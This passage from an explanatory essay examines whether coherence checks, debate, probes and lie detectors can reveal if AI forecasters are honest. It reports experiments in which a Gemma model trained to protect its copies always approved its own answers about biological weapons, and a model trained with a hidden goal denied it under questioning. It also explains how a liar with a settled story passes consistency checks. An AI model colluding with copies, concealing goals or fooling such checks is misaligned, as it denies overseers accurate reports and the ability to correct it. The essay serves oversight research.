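Cross-examination is much less useful against a settled story. It works in the primes example because a consistent debater must commit to a false step, which the judge can find by counting. The second lie about the payment systems has no such step. Every copy can report 10%, 50%, 23.3% and 26%, and the overseer won't find the error until she examines some systems. A debater may also win with an argument so long that neither side can locate its flaw. A newer form of debate is meant to address this, but it assumes that the conclusion isn't sensitive to small changes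 in the probabilities behind it.

Copies of a model also share its habits, so a model that tends to play down a certain flaw will give similar numbers in every conversation. Copies can even protect one another. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025) describes a version of Google's Gemma that researchers trained to protect its copies. It accurately judged whether most answers were dangerous, but it always approved its own answers about biological weapons, even when the researchers questioned its verdict. The transcripts weren't labelled by model, so it had to recognise its own writing.

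### Looking for coherence inside the network

Another way to get past a rehearsed story is to look for the model's beliefs in its internal activity. In 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues used the negation rule for this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They gave a model each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded its internal activity both times. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to turn the two recordings into probabilities p and q that "yes" and "no" were right. The probe never saw the correct answers. It learned by minimising

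(p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 100%. The second discourages the bluffer's answer of 50% to everything. That answer has a penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.01 for answers of 90% and 10%. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about 4% more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led a model to answer wrongly.

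But many things besides truth satisfy the negation rule. A probe that gets every answer backwards has the same penalty as one that gets them all right. In 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that a probe can do equally well by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe that answers "yes" to every question that mentions a banana and "no" to all the others would have a penalty of zero. When the researchers added irrelevant words to the text, probes often learned to detect those words. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, probes often learned Alice's opinion, much as a human simulator would.

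Wen, Ankner and colleagues applied the idea to many answers at once in their 2025 paper *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels that follows simple logical rules and lets the model predict each label from the rest. On tests of mathematical checking and truthfulness, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones. But the method can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. It couldn't discover an arbitrary preference for poems about the sun, and it could settle on what people believe if that stands out more than what is true.

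Other researchers train detectors to recognise lies directly. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that such tools could find knowledge a model never expresses. To illustrate what questioning can miss, the researchers trained a model to include the word "incidentally" in its physics answers. The model denied having a hidden goal, even under pressure, until they gave it a password. They also suggest writing an answer for the model and checking whether a detector flags it as a lie. An overseer could try this with "10% of the systems are flawed", but whether the technique is practical is still unknown. Developers would also need confirmed examples of lies to test the detector on, which Smith and colleagues found hard to obtain.

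### False alarms

Honest models fail coherence checks too, sometimes only because their answers vary at random. Yuan and colleagues' results let us estimate how much this matters for GPT-5.1. Averaging ten independent runs should remove nine-tenths of the squared error from random variation and none of the rest. For an event and its negation, averaging reduced the squared error by 76%, so random variation accounted for about 0.76 / 0.9 = 84% of it. For sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, averaging reduced the error by only 21%, so random variation accounted for less than a quarter of it.

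A few failures are also likely in any long series of checks. Even the perfectly coherent forecaster that Paleka and colleagues imagine for their frequentist test would fail about 1% of the checks that require two quantities to be equal, or 30 out of 3,000, while a liar that always gives the same prepared numbers would fail none. Fluri and colleagues argue that a model that often contradicts itself, even if only through randomness, shouldn't make high-stakes decisions. Such contradictions are a good reason to doubt the model's reliability, but not its honesty.

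Wording causes other false alarms. Paleka and colleagues use a language model to screen their questions, and they warn it about a pair that only looks like a logical implication. If at least half of the world's people live in Asia in 2050, it doesn't follow that Asia has at least three billion residents, because the world population could be 5.8 billion, and half of that is 2.9 billion.

Screening can't guarantee that every set is sound. Yuan and colleagues found no faults in a sample of 50 sets of each kind, but this shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than 5.8% of the sets of each kind were faulty. Even a correct negation can be harder to forecast than the original question. GPT-5.1 had a worse Brier score on the negations (0.176) than on the original questions (0.152), although a coherent forecaster would score the same on both.

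With conditional questions, a model may also read "if" as asking about cause. In the earlier AI lab example, the lab delays 26% of releases, and 5.6% of all releases are both delayed and followed by an incident. A model that reads "if the lab delays" as "if someone makes the lab delay" will give an 8.4% chance of an incident. COND then flags a contradiction because 0.26 × 8.4% is 2.2%, not 5.6%, even though each answer is honest and correct for the question as the model understood it.

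Fluri and colleagues reduce false alarms by mainly using rules that always hold, so every violation is a real error, though this means they miss some errors. They still allow a small change in a chess program's evaluation after it plays its own recommended move, because the evaluation should become slightly more certain as the game nears its end.

### Training a model to be coherent

If coherence were a sign of knowledge or honesty, we might expect making a model more coherent to improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that corrects another model's forecasts. Given a question, the program generates logically related questions and gets the model's forecast for each. It then finds the prices at which the imaginary trader from the arbitrage metric would make the largest guaranteed profit, and uses the trader's price for the original question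 as the corrected forecast.

The corrected forecasts can still disagree. Suppose the model answers 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording and 70% to a rewording of that. ArbitrageForecaster combines each answer with the next, which gives about 55% for the first version and 65% for the second. Repeating this on the corrected forecasts brings them closer together, because neighbouring forecasts then depend on more of the same rewordings.

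This soon becomes expensive. Using all ten rules takes 49 language model calls per question, so four rounds would take 49⁴, or almost six million, and cost roughly $2,500. The researchers therefore tried only three rules, with GPT-4o-mini as the base model. The table shows the average arbitrage metric and the Brier score on news questions after four rounds. Lower is better for both.

| Rule used for correction | NEGATION | PARAPHRASE | EXPEVIDENCE | COND | Brier score |
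|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.185 |
| NEGATION | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| PARAPHRASE | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| NEGATION and PARAPHRASE | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.202 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.173 |

The forecasts became much more coherent on the rules used for correction. But correcting for NEGATION more than doubled the violations of COND, raised the failure rate on AND from 20% to 65%, and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting for EXPEVIDENCE did better, with lower average violations on all ten rules and slightly higher accuracy. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy or coherence on other rules.

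Yuan and colleagues explain why removing a contradiction can make a forecast less accurate. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. This correction improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it wrong. The total squared error still falls, as Predd and colleagues' theorem guarantees, but someone who needed only the first forecast is worse off.

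The researchers' own small revising model did better. They trained it to minimise a roughly equal mix of penalties for inaccuracy, incoherence and moving far from the original forecasts. They then removed one part of the method at a time. The table shows the improvement over GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

| Version | Brier score | Rules about totals | Rules about order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 9.3% | 86% | 83% |
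| No penalty for incoherence | 9.7% | 52% | 37% |
| No access to GPT-5.1's reasoning | 2.7% | 82% | 79% |
| Repeated runs instead of related questions | 8.9% | 58% | 50% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts, no training | 2.8% | 100% | 100% |

The rules about order cover cases like the two winning margins. Without the penalty for incoherence, the forecasts were much less coherent but no less accurate. Removing the reasoning took away most of the gain in accuracy but barely affected coherence. Developers can therefore train a model to be coherent without teaching it much about the events, so its later coherence is weaker evidence of knowledge.

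Andrews and Sarkar suggest using a bettor's guaranteed profit as a training signal, since developers can calculate it exactly without waiting for outcomes. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to do well on such a measure without forecasting any better. They propose training against an adversary that looks for the checks the model is most likely to fail. This would catch a model that had memorised a few rules, but not the coin-tosser, which satisfies every check that follows from the laws of probability. To avoid rewarding such a model, developers also have to score some of the forecasts against outcomes.
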